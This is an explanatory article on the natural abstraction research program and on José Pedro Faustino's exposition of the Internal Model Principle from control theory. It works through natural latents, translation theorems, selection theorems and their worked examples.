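# José Pedro Faustino's work and the natural abstraction research program

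## The natural abstraction program and Faustino's place in it

The natural abstraction program is theoretical research in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. John Wentworth and David Lorell lead the program, and they study when different minds that learn about the same world must end up with the same concepts. José Pedro Faustino, a mathematics and computer science student from São Paulo, has worked on the related question of when a system that behaves well must contain a model of its surroundings. He took up this question as a fellow at Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group in agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what agents are and how they work.

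The program started from the problem that two people can agree on every prediction and still think about the world in different terms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy case in which Alice and Bob watch the same stream of numbers and would accept the same bets on what comes next. Alice thinks of the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big, complicated neural network. Alice's model contains a quantity, the bias of the die, that nobody sees directly but that helps explain the numbers. Such a quantity is called a latent variable, or latent, and the numbers that both can see are called observables. The fact that Alice and Bob make the same bets does not settle whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to the bias of Alice's die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect this problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine,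 who popularized the point that models with identical testable predictions can have radically different insides.

The program's hope for aligning AI depends on the answer. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes a plan to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks) reliable, look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, and then redirect the AI's own search process toward it. If an AI's concepts have no counterparts in human thought, there may be no suitable concept to find.

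### The hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds learning about the same world will converge on largely the same high-level concepts, and that the cause lies mostly in the world rather than in the minds.

Wentworth illustrates this with a gas in a box. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would begin with some uncertainty about a real gas, so its detailed knowledge of the molecules would soon become useless. Only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged stay useful: the total energy (or equivalently the temperature), the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human and an alien who both want to predict the gas will therefore use the same quantities, however differently their minds work.

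Nobody has a comparable derivation for everyday concepts like "tree" or "promise", so the case for them rests on observation. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Researchers also find structure inside neural networks that humans can interpret, and engineers have had success grafting parts of one network onto another. This is decent evidence that convergence happens, but weaker evidence about why, since babies have the same kind of brain as their parents and many neural networks learn from material that humans produced. *Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of its members' work, includes a post that rejects the hypothesis on roughly these grounds.

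Past convergence is also no guarantee about the next AI system. A guarantee needs a condition that someone can check.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell propose a condition that Alice could check in her own model. If her latent meets it, the latent has a counterpart in Bob's model, whatever Bob's model looks like. Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning they assign probabilities and revise them in light of evidence. They assign the same probabilities to at least two observables, X1 and X2, and agree on where one stops and the other starts, but they may disagree about other things they observe. Each agent has its own latent, written Λ.

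The definition uses two quantities from information theory. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X1) is the average number of additional bits needed to determine Λ when X1 is known, so it is zero if X1 determines Λ. The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | Λ) is the average number of bits that X1 provides about X2 when Λ is already known. It is zero if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ.

A latent Λ is a natural latent over X1 and X2, to within an error ε, if it satisfies both of these conditions:

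- **Mediation:** I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε. To someone who knows Λ, either observable is almost no help in predicting the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε. Either observable alone is almost enough to work out Λ.

When ε is zero, the conditions hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell write the mediation error as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With two observables, this equals the conditional mutual information above. The version of redundancy given here defines a deterministic natural latent. There is also a stochastic kind, which may contain noise that no observable reveals.

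Their standard example is again a gas, this time at thermal equilibrium. Let X1 be the exact state of the molecules in one chunk of the gas, X2 the exact state in another chunk some distance away, and Λ the temperature. Both chunks have the same temperature, and each contains enough molecules to work it out very precisely, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk doesn't help predict how they move in the other, which gives mediation.

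Changing the latent breaks one condition or the other. If Alice's latent consists of the temperature and the position of a particular molecule in the left-hand chunk, mediation still holds, but redundancy fails because the right-hand chunk holds no information about that molecule. If the latent leaves out the temperature, mediation fails because someone who finds that the left-hand chunk is hot learns that the right-hand chunk is hot too. Roughly speaking, a natural latent has to contain everything that the two observables share and nothing else.

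Many useful latents meet only one of the test's two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The bias of a die mediates between the rolls, since the rolls are independent given the bias, but it is not redundant, because nobody can read it off a single roll. The color of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. But two patches may also share other features, such as the lighting, in which case the color alone does not mediate between them.

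For example, let X1 consist of two fair coin flips, B and N1, and let X2 consist of the same flip B and a separate flip N2. The arithmetic for three candidate latents is as follows.

| Latent Λ | I(X1; X2 given Λ) | H(Λ given X1) | H(Λ given X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B and N1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Nothing (a constant) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only B is natural. Suppose Alice uses B as her latent and Bob uses B and N1 together. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, since he can ignore N1, but nobody could recover Bob's from hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that, among latents that satisfy mediation, the natural ones are exactly those that Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model.

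Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and let X2 be a copy of it that comes out wrong 10% of the time. If Λ is a constant, the mediation error is about 0.53 bits. If Λ is X1 itself, mediation is perfect, but someone who sees only X2 still lacks about 0.47 bits of information about Λ. Both errors are large for variables that carry one bit each. In the exact case, a natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the observables are independent given that shared value. Real observables rarely meet these conditions, and the interesting cases in practice are mostly approximate, so it matters that the definition allows an error of ε.

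It is less clear how far the idea extends beyond physics. *Natural Latents The Concepts* suggests that the general properties of dogs form a natural latent between individual dogs, which would explain why it is useful to have a concept of "dog" separate from knowledge of any particular dog. Dogs seem to fit the definition less closely than temperature does. A single chihuahua is a good guide to how many legs dogs have but a poor guide to how large they grow, so redundancy in the strict sense can cover only the properties that each dog displays on its own.

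### Selection theorems

The definition of a natural latent assumes that Alice and Bob have models containing latents, which may not hold for an arbitrary system. Dovetail's researchers often discuss the awkward case of a lookup table, a huge list that pairs every situation with the right response. It would behave like an agent that understands its surroundings and plans ahead, even though it is only a list.

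A selection theorem is a theorem that systems selected for some behavior must have some internal structure. The selection could be biological evolution, the training of a neural network, or an engineer throwing out designs that do not work. The structure could be a world model, a general ability to search for plans, or a division into modules. Such a theorem needs a further condition to rule out the lookup table. Size is an obvious candidate because, as one of the posts in *Our Writings* notes, a table with enough entries takes a longer program than one that computes the answers.

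Both lines of work were part of Wentworth's plan early on. AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of an AI safety interview podcast, covers selection theorems and natural abstractions, as well as agency in *E. coli* and financial markets. Work on natural latents concerns which concepts different minds share, while selection theorems concern which systems must have a model at all. An argument that a future AI will share human concepts seems to need both, because a theorem about translating latents doesn't apply to a system that has none.

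Few selection theorems have both clear assumptions and interesting conclusions. The best-known candidate is the Good Regulator Theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. People still dispute whether their paper shows this. Dovetail's members have proved a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment that tries to keep an output's entropy low. Faustino worked on another candidate, the Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory which says that, under stated conditions, a successful regulator contains a model of its environment.

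### Dovetail and Faustino

Dovetail's mission statement, as quoted in *Agent Foundations Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, is to make the arrival of powerful AI safer through basic mathematics about the nature of AI agents. Altair, a former fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, runs Dovetail's research fellowship with Alfred Harwood, who has a PhD in physics. Fellows usually publish their work as posts on the forum LessWrong. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the fellowship Faustino took part in. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a later fellow's work.

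The group leans toward selection theorems and the structure of agents, but it also has ties to the other half of the program. Daniel C, another contributor, lists natural latents among his interests. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof about stochastic natural latents in 2025, and Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw in it. Lorell acknowledges this in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), which presents a computer-checked replacement.

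Faustino's background is in mathematics. Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes him as an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo who had done research on partial differential equations and first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp, a program for Brazilian students. He then received a grant to work through researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and he created and taught CondorXL, a deep learning course for the camp's alumni. He prefers theory and proving theorems.

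His writing for the fellowship is a two-part series, and both parts belong to the selection theorem line:

- *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* builds a simplified version of the theorem from elementary facts about sets and functions.
- *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* proves the general version, works through an example and asks whether the result counts as a selection theorem.

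Faustino's two posts are about the internal model principle, not natural latents. The general theorem comes from the control theorists Kai Cai and W. M. Wonham. Faustino introduces it to readers with little mathematics and assesses what it would need before anyone could use it to draw conclusions about agents. Harwood wrote a companion piece, *The Internal Model Principle*, with the same question in mind, and thanks Faustino in it for comments on the draft. Faustino's first post introduces the principle as something that "could be considered a selection theorem". By the end of the second he is more doubtful, mainly because the controller in the theorem tracks its environment but never acts on it.

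## Faustino's explanation of the Internal Model Principle

A car's cruise control illustrates the principle. On a long, steady climb, the engine needs a constant amount of extra throttle, and a common kind of controller finds that amount by keeping a running total of the speed error. Once the car is back at the set speed, the error is zero, so the total stops changing and the throttle holds steady. The slope and the total are then both constant, so they follow the same rule. The component that keeps the total is called an integrator, and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) gives it as a familiar example of an internal model.

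Engineers first proved the principle for linear systems. The version Faustino explains uses only sets and functions, so it covers any system that changes state by a fixed rule. This generality comes with a weaker sense of "model" than most readers would expect.

### The simplified theorem

Let X be the set of states a system can be in, and let α be its update rule, so that a system in state x moves to state α(x) at the next time step. A controller observes the system through a map γ. When the system is in state x, the controller is in state γ(x), which represents all the information the controller currently has about x. Faustino introduces the controller and system as a friendly AI overseeing a more powerful one, but the proof doesn't depend on this interpretation.

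The map γ can lose information. Faustino borrows Cai and Wonham's example of a perfectly accurate voltmeter that displays only two decimal places. Every voltage between 1.225 and 1.235 gives the reading 1.23, so someone looking at the display cannot tell these voltages apart.

The feedback condition says that states which look alike to the controller still look alike one step later:

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

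This is enough to give the controller its own update rule, αC. The controller state that follows c is αC(c) = γ(α(x)), where x is any system state with γ(x) = c and α(x) is the system state that follows x. There may be many choices of x, but the feedback condition ensures that they all give the same answer. The rule satisfies αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x, or αC∘γ = γ∘α for short. No other rule does, because every controller state is γ(x) for some x, so the equation determines the state that follows it. The controller can therefore track the system using only its own current state, without further input from the system.

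In Faustino's example, a robot walks along the integers one step at a time, so α(n) = n + 1, and the controller registers only whether the robot's position is even or odd. Each step takes even positions to odd ones and odd positions to even ones, so the feedback condition holds and αC swaps "even" and "odd". The controller will always track parity correctly, but its states don't record that the robot is getting farther away. A controller with a single state would be even less informative and would still satisfy the condition, because it would map every position to the same state.

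Faustino adds an observability condition to exclude such cases. For a starting state x, the controller receives the observations γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α(α(x))) and so on. Observability requires that two different starting states never produce the same sequence. The walking robot violates this condition because positions 2 and 4 both produce even, odd, even, odd forever.

One system that satisfies it is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, with an update rule that doubles the number and drops any digit before the point. Doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, so a controller that observes only the first digit after the point will observe every digit in turn. The number can therefore be identified from the whole sequence of observations, though not from any single one. However, this system fails the feedback condition. The numbers 0.001 and 0.011 both give the observation 0, but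 after one doubling they become 0.01 and 0.11, which give 0 and 1.

Suppose that both conditions hold and that γ(x) = γ(y). By feedback, the values of γ are still equal after one step, and therefore after every later step. Observability then implies that x = y. So γ is one-to-one, and the controller is an exact copy of the system with the states renamed.

Faustino considers this too strong. The controller would need as many states as the system it monitors, and a single observation would have to reveal the system's complete state. One would expect an overseer to be simpler than a superintelligence, and a theorem about controllers with partial information would be more interesting.

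### The general theorem

The general version allows for a larger world. In Faustino's running example, a controller runs the heaters and air conditioning to keep a chemical plant at a constant temperature while the weather changes. A state x in X now describes the weather, the controller and the plant together, and γ(x) is the controller's part of that state. K is the set of good world states, for instance those in which the plant is at the right temperature.

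The environment has its own set of states E and changes by its own rule αE, which the plant and the controller cannot influence. The theorem places the environment inside the world by assigning each environment state e a different complete world state i(e). Applying αE and then i must give the same world state as applying i and then the world's rule α, so i(αE(e)) = α(i(e)). The set of all these world states is called Ẽ, and a world that starts in Ẽ never leaves it.

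The theorem has three conditions:

- **Feedback:** if x and y are good states and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
- **Regulation:** every state in Ẽ is a good state.
- **Observability:** two different states in Ẽ eventually give the controller different observations.

It also considers only those controller states that occur in some good state. Feedback now has to hold only on K, so the controller may depend on outside information when the system is not in a good state. "Feedback" is an odd name for a condition under which the controller does not depend on its surroundings. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* traces the name to the standard control loop, where the controller's only outside input is an error signal. In a good state the error is zero, so the controller can use only its own state.

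From these conditions Cai and Wonham draw three conclusions:

1. There is exactly one rule αC on the controller's states such that αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every good state x.
2. The same equation holds on Ẽ, so the controller's own rule tracks the environment.
3. γ is one-to-one on Ẽ, so different environment states go with different controller states.

The argument for αC is the same as before, with x chosen from the good states. The tracking result follows because every state in Ẽ is good. For the last conclusion, suppose that two states in Ẽ look alike to the controller. By feedback, they still look alike one step later. Since the world has not left Ẽ, both states are still good and feedback applies again. They therefore look alike forever, so by observability they are the same state. This argument would not work on K, because the world can leave K, and the feedback condition does not cover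 states outside it.

Faustino's written proof of that last conclusion contains an error. He defines observability on Ẽ but then applies it to K. To connect the two, he compares the sets of pairs of states that the controller cannot tell apart after n steps, and claims that the set for K is contained in the set for Ẽ. Ẽ is the smaller set of states, so its set of pairs is contained in the one for K. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the next line of the proof follows from the correct inclusion. The comparison is also unnecessary if observability holds on Ẽ, which is where Wonham assumes it.

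The controller now needs at least as many states as the environment, but the world as a whole can have far more. The number of states in the environment depends partly on who describes it. Faustino points out that if the description of the plant's surroundings omits the quality of the incoming water, the controller could satisfy the theorem and the plant could still run badly.

In his worked example, a target moves around a circle of N squares, numbered 0 to N − 1, and an agent tries to be on the same square. In the world state (i, j), the target is on square i and the agent is on square j. The target moves forward one square at every step. The agent also moves forward one square if they are on the same square, and otherwise stays still. The good states are those with i = j. The controller's state is the agent's position, so γ(i, j) = j.

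Take N = 5 and start from (3, 0). The world moves to (4, 0), then to (0, 0), then to (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The agent waits for the target to come round and then travels with it. Ẽ consists of the five states from (0, 0) to (4, 4), all of them good. Feedback holds on these states but not everywhere: from (3, 3) the agent moves on to square 4, while from (1, 3) it stays on square 3. The simplified theorem therefore could not have covered this world, which has 25 states to the controller's five. The general theorem does, and αC moves the agent from j to j + 1, and from 4 back to 0. (Faustino's final formula for αC also has a case for i ≠ j. That case belongs to the world's rule α, since αC may depend only on the agent's position.)

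Faustino explains in what sense this is a model by comparing two ways a dog might chase a beetle. The dog can run to where it sees the beetle, find that the beetle has moved, and set off again, or it can run to where the beetle will be. The controller in the theorem works the second way, changing in step with its environment without needing new information.

### What Faustino adds

The general theorem is Cai and Wonham's. Faustino contributes a simplified version, the special case where the environment is the whole world and every state is good. He also adds worked examples, a proof that spells out each step, and an assessment of the theorem as a selection theorem.

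Faustino leaves out some of what Wonham covers. Wonham assumes that the world ends up in Ẽ wherever it starts, as it does within N − 1 steps in the circle example, while Faustino doesn't address how the world gets there. In a further result, Wonham derives the feedback condition instead of assuming it. Suppose regulation remains perfect when the parameters of the environment, the plant and the controller change. Suppose also that changes to the environment and the plant can take them through all their states while the controller's present and next states remain the same. Then the controller's next state cannot depend on the environment or the plant, which is the feedback condition. This gives some reason to expect feedback in a robust controller, although the second assumption is strong.

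In the circle example, the conclusion was visible from the start because γ(i, i) = i is plainly one-to-one. The same will happen in any example, because feedback and observability together are equivalent to γ being one-to-one on Ẽ, so checking the conditions also checks the conclusion. This probably explains why Faustino found it "really hard" to come up with non-trivial examples, especially ones that satisfy both conditions. He asks readers to send him some. A commenter on Harwood's explanation asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right, and that Wonham adds the claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work. The theorem can't settle whether that claim is true.

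### From controllers to agents

Faustino's other criticisms are about how the theorem's controller differs from an agent. The dynamics are deterministic, so the theorem cannot describe decisions under uncertainty. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because the theorem is about systems that have already settled down, and many of those behave almost deterministically. The bigger problem is that the controller doesn't act on its environment. He compares this to a self-driving car whose environment would be in the same states whether the car was at position 10 or position 20, moving or parked.

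He then compares the theorem with the agent-like structure problem, which asks when agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure (roughly, a world model and a search process). Altair has sketched a loose formal version of the problem, in which an ideal answer would take a policy's performance across many environments and give a minimum amount of structure that the policy must have. It would also need some way to exclude lookup tables. The Internal Model Principle only separates good states from all others, with no scale of performance, and it fixes αC uniquely, so there is only one policy to assess. Faustino proposes extending the theorem to show that systems which regulate approximately have approximate models, and to cover controllers that regulate the world outside them. He expects that a theorem with both extensions would count as a selection theorem.

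In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), Harwood concludes that the theorem's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behavior. They are not necessary because a controller can keep a system in good states while constantly correcting itself, which violates the feedback condition. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues give noise as a case where constant correction is required, because a controller must react to the noise to hold a noisy system within a margin of error.

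To show that the conditions are not sufficient, Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other in the theorem's sense, but smashing the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth, whereas an agent's world model should change when the world does. Harwood also adapts an example from the philosopher Imran Thobani, in which high and low waves reach a beach in alternate hours. If the wave at hour zero is high, it throws a radioactive rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. From the rock's slow decay, one can tell whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Together with the rock's location, this reveals whether the present wave is high or low. The rock therefore satisfies the conditions and "models" the waves, although it controls nothing.

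Faustino's pairing i assumes that each environment state goes with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption that Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. The rock example shows how it can fail, since a high wave can go with a rock on the beach after an even number of hours or a rock on the seabed after an odd number. Without the assumption, Baltieri and colleagues still get a theorem, but the controller is a simplified model of the whole system, including the controller, rather than of the environment alone.

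Harwood adds that an agent needs to know about bad states as well as good ones, since its job is to get from bad states to good ones. A later Dovetail fellow tried to answer several of these objections by dropping feedback and observability and making the controller's next move part of how the world changes. Someone who knows what the controller would do in every state can then rule out some of the ways the world might work, and whatever this reveals about the world counts as the controller's model. The proposal covers bad states and lets the controller affect the world, but it is a definition rather than a theorem, and it doesn't yet deal with optimization or randomness.

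### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem has randomness but no dynamics. The environment is in a random state S, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together produce an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes Z as predictable as possible. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) explains the argument and the gap in it. If a good regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same S, they must all lead to the same outcome, so it would do equally well if it always gave one of them. R is then a function of S, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. But this shows only that some good regulator is a function of the environment's state, not that every one is.

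The function may also be constant. In Thobani's example, the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a good regulator and, by this definition, a model of where the hole is. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (reposted 2023) proposes a repair in which limiting how much information the regulator can pass along forces the simplest optimal regulator to build a model.

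The closest result so far to the theorem Faustino wanted about controllers that act comes from outside Dovetail. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues consider an agent that acts on its environment, receives a sensor reading and updates its state. They count it as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good joint agent-environment states that the pair never leaves once inside. They interpret the environment states that occur with a given agent state in R as the ones the agent believes possible when in that state. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each reading, the new set contains every environment state consistent with the old set and the reading.

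Faustino's circle fits this scheme if the agent has a sensor that detects whether the target is on its square. R is then the set of states with i = j, and an agent on square 3 counts as believing that the target is there too. The theorem also applies when the agent observes only part of its surroundings, so it covers a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in.

The theorem still assumes deterministic dynamics, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to randomness is not obvious. It also does not exclude trivial models. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator with a single state, so it has a single "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this because in their theory a model is an interpretation that an observer can choose to adopt, and an observer has little reason to adopt one for a doorstop. The theorem does not measure how much the agent's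 state has to respond to its environment before the interpretation becomes useful.

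## Natural latents and how Faustino's results compare with them

Faustino's two posts don't discuss natural latents. Wentworth, Lorell and a few others developed that theory. One of them, Harwood, also commented on a draft of Faustino's first post. The two lines of work can be compared because each gives conditions under which the contents of one system must correspond to something outside it. A small example shows where the conditions agree and where they differ.

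### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice has a natural latent Λ over the observables X1 and X2, and Bob has a latent M that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ is then at least approximately a function of M.

In the gas example, Alice's latent is the temperature, and Bob's is some unfamiliar collection of numbers. A latent that doesn't determine the temperature can't mediate between the chunks, so Bob's numbers must determine it, whatever else they contain.

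With errors in bits, the guarantee is:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2).

The proof splits the uncertainty about Λ that remains once M is known into the part that learning X1 would remove and the part that it would leave. The part it would leave is at most H(Λ | X1). To bound the other part, note that X2 almost determines Λ, so once M is known, X1 can provide at most H(Λ | X2) more bits about Λ than it provides about X2. It provides I(X1; X2 | M) bits about X2, so the part it would remove is at most I(X1; X2 | M) + H(Λ | X2). Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

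If each of the three errors is 0.01 bits, at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same theorem, leaves open whether a small conditional entropy means that one variable equals a function of the other with high probability. It does, because a standard bound in information theory limits the probability that the best guess is wrong to half the conditional entropy. Bob's best guess at Alice's latent would therefore be wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

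The inequality uses the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's, but not the mediation of Alice's. Even the color of the bicycle, which is redundant but not natural, must therefore have a counterpart in Bob's model. Alice's latent does have to be redundant, because Bob's latent could be X1 or X2. X1 mediates trivially, since someone who knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it, and the same is true of X2. A latent that Alice can be sure of finding in every such model must therefore be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is what redundancy means.

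If Alice's latent mediates, every redundant latent in anyone's model is a function of hers. A natural latent is therefore the smallest latent that mediates and the largest that is redundant. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each can work out the other's, so the two latents are the same up to a change of labels.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how well Bob's M mediates between X1 and X2. If M is a constant, the first term on the right equals all the dependence between X1 and X2, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The theorem also doesn't show how to find M, so someone who wanted to apply it to a neural network would first have to find a set of internal variables that mediates.

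When no natural latent exists, Alice might settle for the largest redundant latent, since that would contain everything she could be sure of sharing. If redundancy is exact and the observables have finitely many values, a largest one always exists, because combining two exactly redundant latents gives another.

In the approximate case, the errors add up. Let X1 be a thousand fair coin flips and X2 a copy in which each flip has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Any single flip is redundant to within about 0.011 bits, but the error for all thousand flips together is about 11 bits. It is an open question whether some approximate version of a largest redundant latent always exists, and how best to define it.

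### Latents that contain noise

The theorem requires each observable to nearly determine Alice's latent, and many useful latents don't meet this condition. A reply to *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) gives the example of a coin labeled with its exact bias. X1 is the number of heads in many tosses, and X2 is the number in another 200 tosses. The label Λ mediates between the two counts, which estimate the bias about equally well. But no count reveals the label's last digits, so H(Λ | X1) is large.

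Stochastic natural latents allow for this. They keep the mediation condition, but redundancy now requires only that I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2) be small, meaning that each observable adds little information about the latent once the other is known. The coin example meets even this condition only roughly, because a second batch of tosses as large as the first narrows the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, which is half a bit of information regardless of batch size.

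Translation is weaker for stochastic latents. Bob's latent will contain whatever the observables reveal about Alice's, but he cannot recover the noise in hers. Wentworth and Lorell say that their first paper on natural latents had an "ugly and confusing caveat" running through it because it used the stochastic kind. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of comparable size, which would let them avoid the problem. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

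The same reply suggests that the deterministic latent for the coin might keep only the first binary digit of the label, which shows roughly whether the coin favors heads. Either count will usually reveal that digit. But one digit is probably too few. If the biases vary widely, a very high first count is a good reason to expect a very high second one even among coins that favor heads, so the digit doesn't mediate. The latent has to keep enough digits to mediate, but few enough that they can be recovered from each count, and it isn't obvious that this is always possible.

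In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood worked out the errors of some simple candidates. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is I(X1; X2). A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, and its redundancy error is H(X1 | X2). A copy of X2 also mediates perfectly, and its redundancy error is H(X2 | X1). The best of the three is therefore a deterministic latent whose largest error is no greater than the smallest of these quantities. These candidates don't help with the gas, because the constant omits the temperature and either copy includes every molecule in a chunk.

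By August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had the proof, and published it as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The argument redrew the latent at random using only one observable, and it relied on a lemma that this could increase the errors only by a limited factor. Gillen and Harwood found that the step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. The translation theorem still held, since it starts from a deterministic latent and doesn't need the conversion. But Wentworth and Lorell had switched to deterministic latents partly because the conversion seemed to show that this lost little generality, and for a year they had no proof of that.

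Lorell produced the replacement in August 2026 after about a month of work with AI models, which wrote the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It applies to any two observables with finitely many values. Some function of the observables has deterministic errors that sum to at most C times the summed stochastic errors of any latent. Lorell's value for C was 1771. Other contributors, also using AI models, reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

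The true constant is probably much smaller. Gillen and Harwood's numerical work had suggested a worst case of about 1.8, and Lorell's tests gave 1.838. A later contributor showed that C must be at least 1.948, so both estimates were slightly too low.

The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent's errors total 0.001 bits, then C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 0.1 bits, which is useful. With C = 1771, the bound would be about 1.8 bits, which is useless for a latent that answers a yes-or-no question.

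There is also still no readable explanation of why the theorem is true. Lorell chose not to write the proof out in prose and hopes for a simpler one.

The theorem has to be about the sum of the errors. In the earlier example, X1 is a coin flip and X2 is a copy that comes out wrong 10% of the time. A noisy latent that shows X1 on a random 1% of occasions and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors totaling 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits. Every other function of the observables has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times those of the noisy latent. That ratio would grow if the noisy latent showed X1 less often, so no fixed multiple of its redundancy errors could bound those of a function that mediates at least as well as it does.

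### Copies and abstractions

The theorem in Faustino's second post implies a translation result of its own, although he doesn't make it explicit. Suppose two chemical plants are in the same weather, and each has a controller that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Once both plants have settled down, each controller has a different state for every state of the weather. The first controller's state therefore determines the state of the weather, which determines the second controller's state. The controllers also update in step, so this translation stays correct.

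This depends on observability, the condition that different starting states eventually give the controller different observations. Without it, two controllers can track the same system with no translation between their states. For the robot walking along the integers, one controller could register whether the position is even or odd, and another its remainder after division by three. Both satisfy the feedback condition, since each controller's next state depends only on its present one, but knowing that the position is even doesn't help determine the remainder. Observability guarantees agreement by making each controller copy the whole environment, while natural latents can guarantee agreement on much less.

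Two counters that each show a number from 0 to 7 illustrate the difference. Let X1 be the number a counter shows now, with all eight equally likely, and X2 the number it shows one step later. The first counter always advances by 1, going from 7 back to 0. The second advances by a random odd number, with 1, 3, 5 and 7 equally likely, and also wraps around. The errors of three candidate latents, in bits, are as follows.

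| Counter | Latent Λ | I(X1; X2 given Λ) | H(Λ given X1) | H(Λ given X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advances by 1 | Constant | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always advances by 1 | Parity of X1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always advances by 1 | X1 itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advances by a random odd number | Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advances by a random odd number | Parity of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advances by a random odd number | X1 itself | 0 | 0 | 2 |

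For the regular counter, parity is redundant because odd and even numbers always alternate. It fails mediation because, even when you know the number is even, knowing which of the four even numbers it is tells you which odd number comes next. The natural latent is the number itself. Faustino's conditions give the same result, since a controller that registers the number satisfies both feedback and observability, while one that registers only parity satisfies feedback but fails observability, as it did for the walking robot.

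The agreement is expected because, in any deterministic system, the complete next state is a natural latent between the present state and the next one. The present state, X1, determines the next state through the update rule, and gives no further information about it once it is known. If the system has finitely many states and has settled into repeating them, the next state also determines the present one. The natural latent is then a full copy of the present state, as in the Internal Model Principle, because there is no noise to remove detail between steps.

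In the irregular counter, by contrast, an even number is followed by an odd one, and all four odd numbers are equally likely, so knowing the exact present number doesn't improve the prediction. Parity is an exact natural latent here, and X1 contains two bits that can't be recovered from the next observation.

The deterministic Internal Model Principle doesn't apply to this counter, because the counter has no rule α that takes each state to a single next state. Treating the list of all future random steps as part of the counter's state would restore determinism, and the theorem would then apply. But a faithful controller would need a different state for every possible list, so its state would have to encode all of the counter's future steps.

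A better repair is to describe the environment by parity alone. Parity follows a fixed rule, and a controller with two states can copy it faithfully. Faustino noticed the same freedom to choose how the environment is described in his example of the plant's water quality. The principle can accommodate an abstraction if someone has already made it by choosing what counts as an environment state. The natural latent conditions give a way to make that choice.

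A natural latent isn't always something a controller could track by itself. Suppose a display shows the last two results of a series of fair coin flips, with each new result replacing the older of the two. The natural latent between one display and the next is the single flip that appears in both. A step later, the natural latent is a new flip, which the old one doesn't help predict. A controller whose state was the shared flip would therefore violate the feedback condition.

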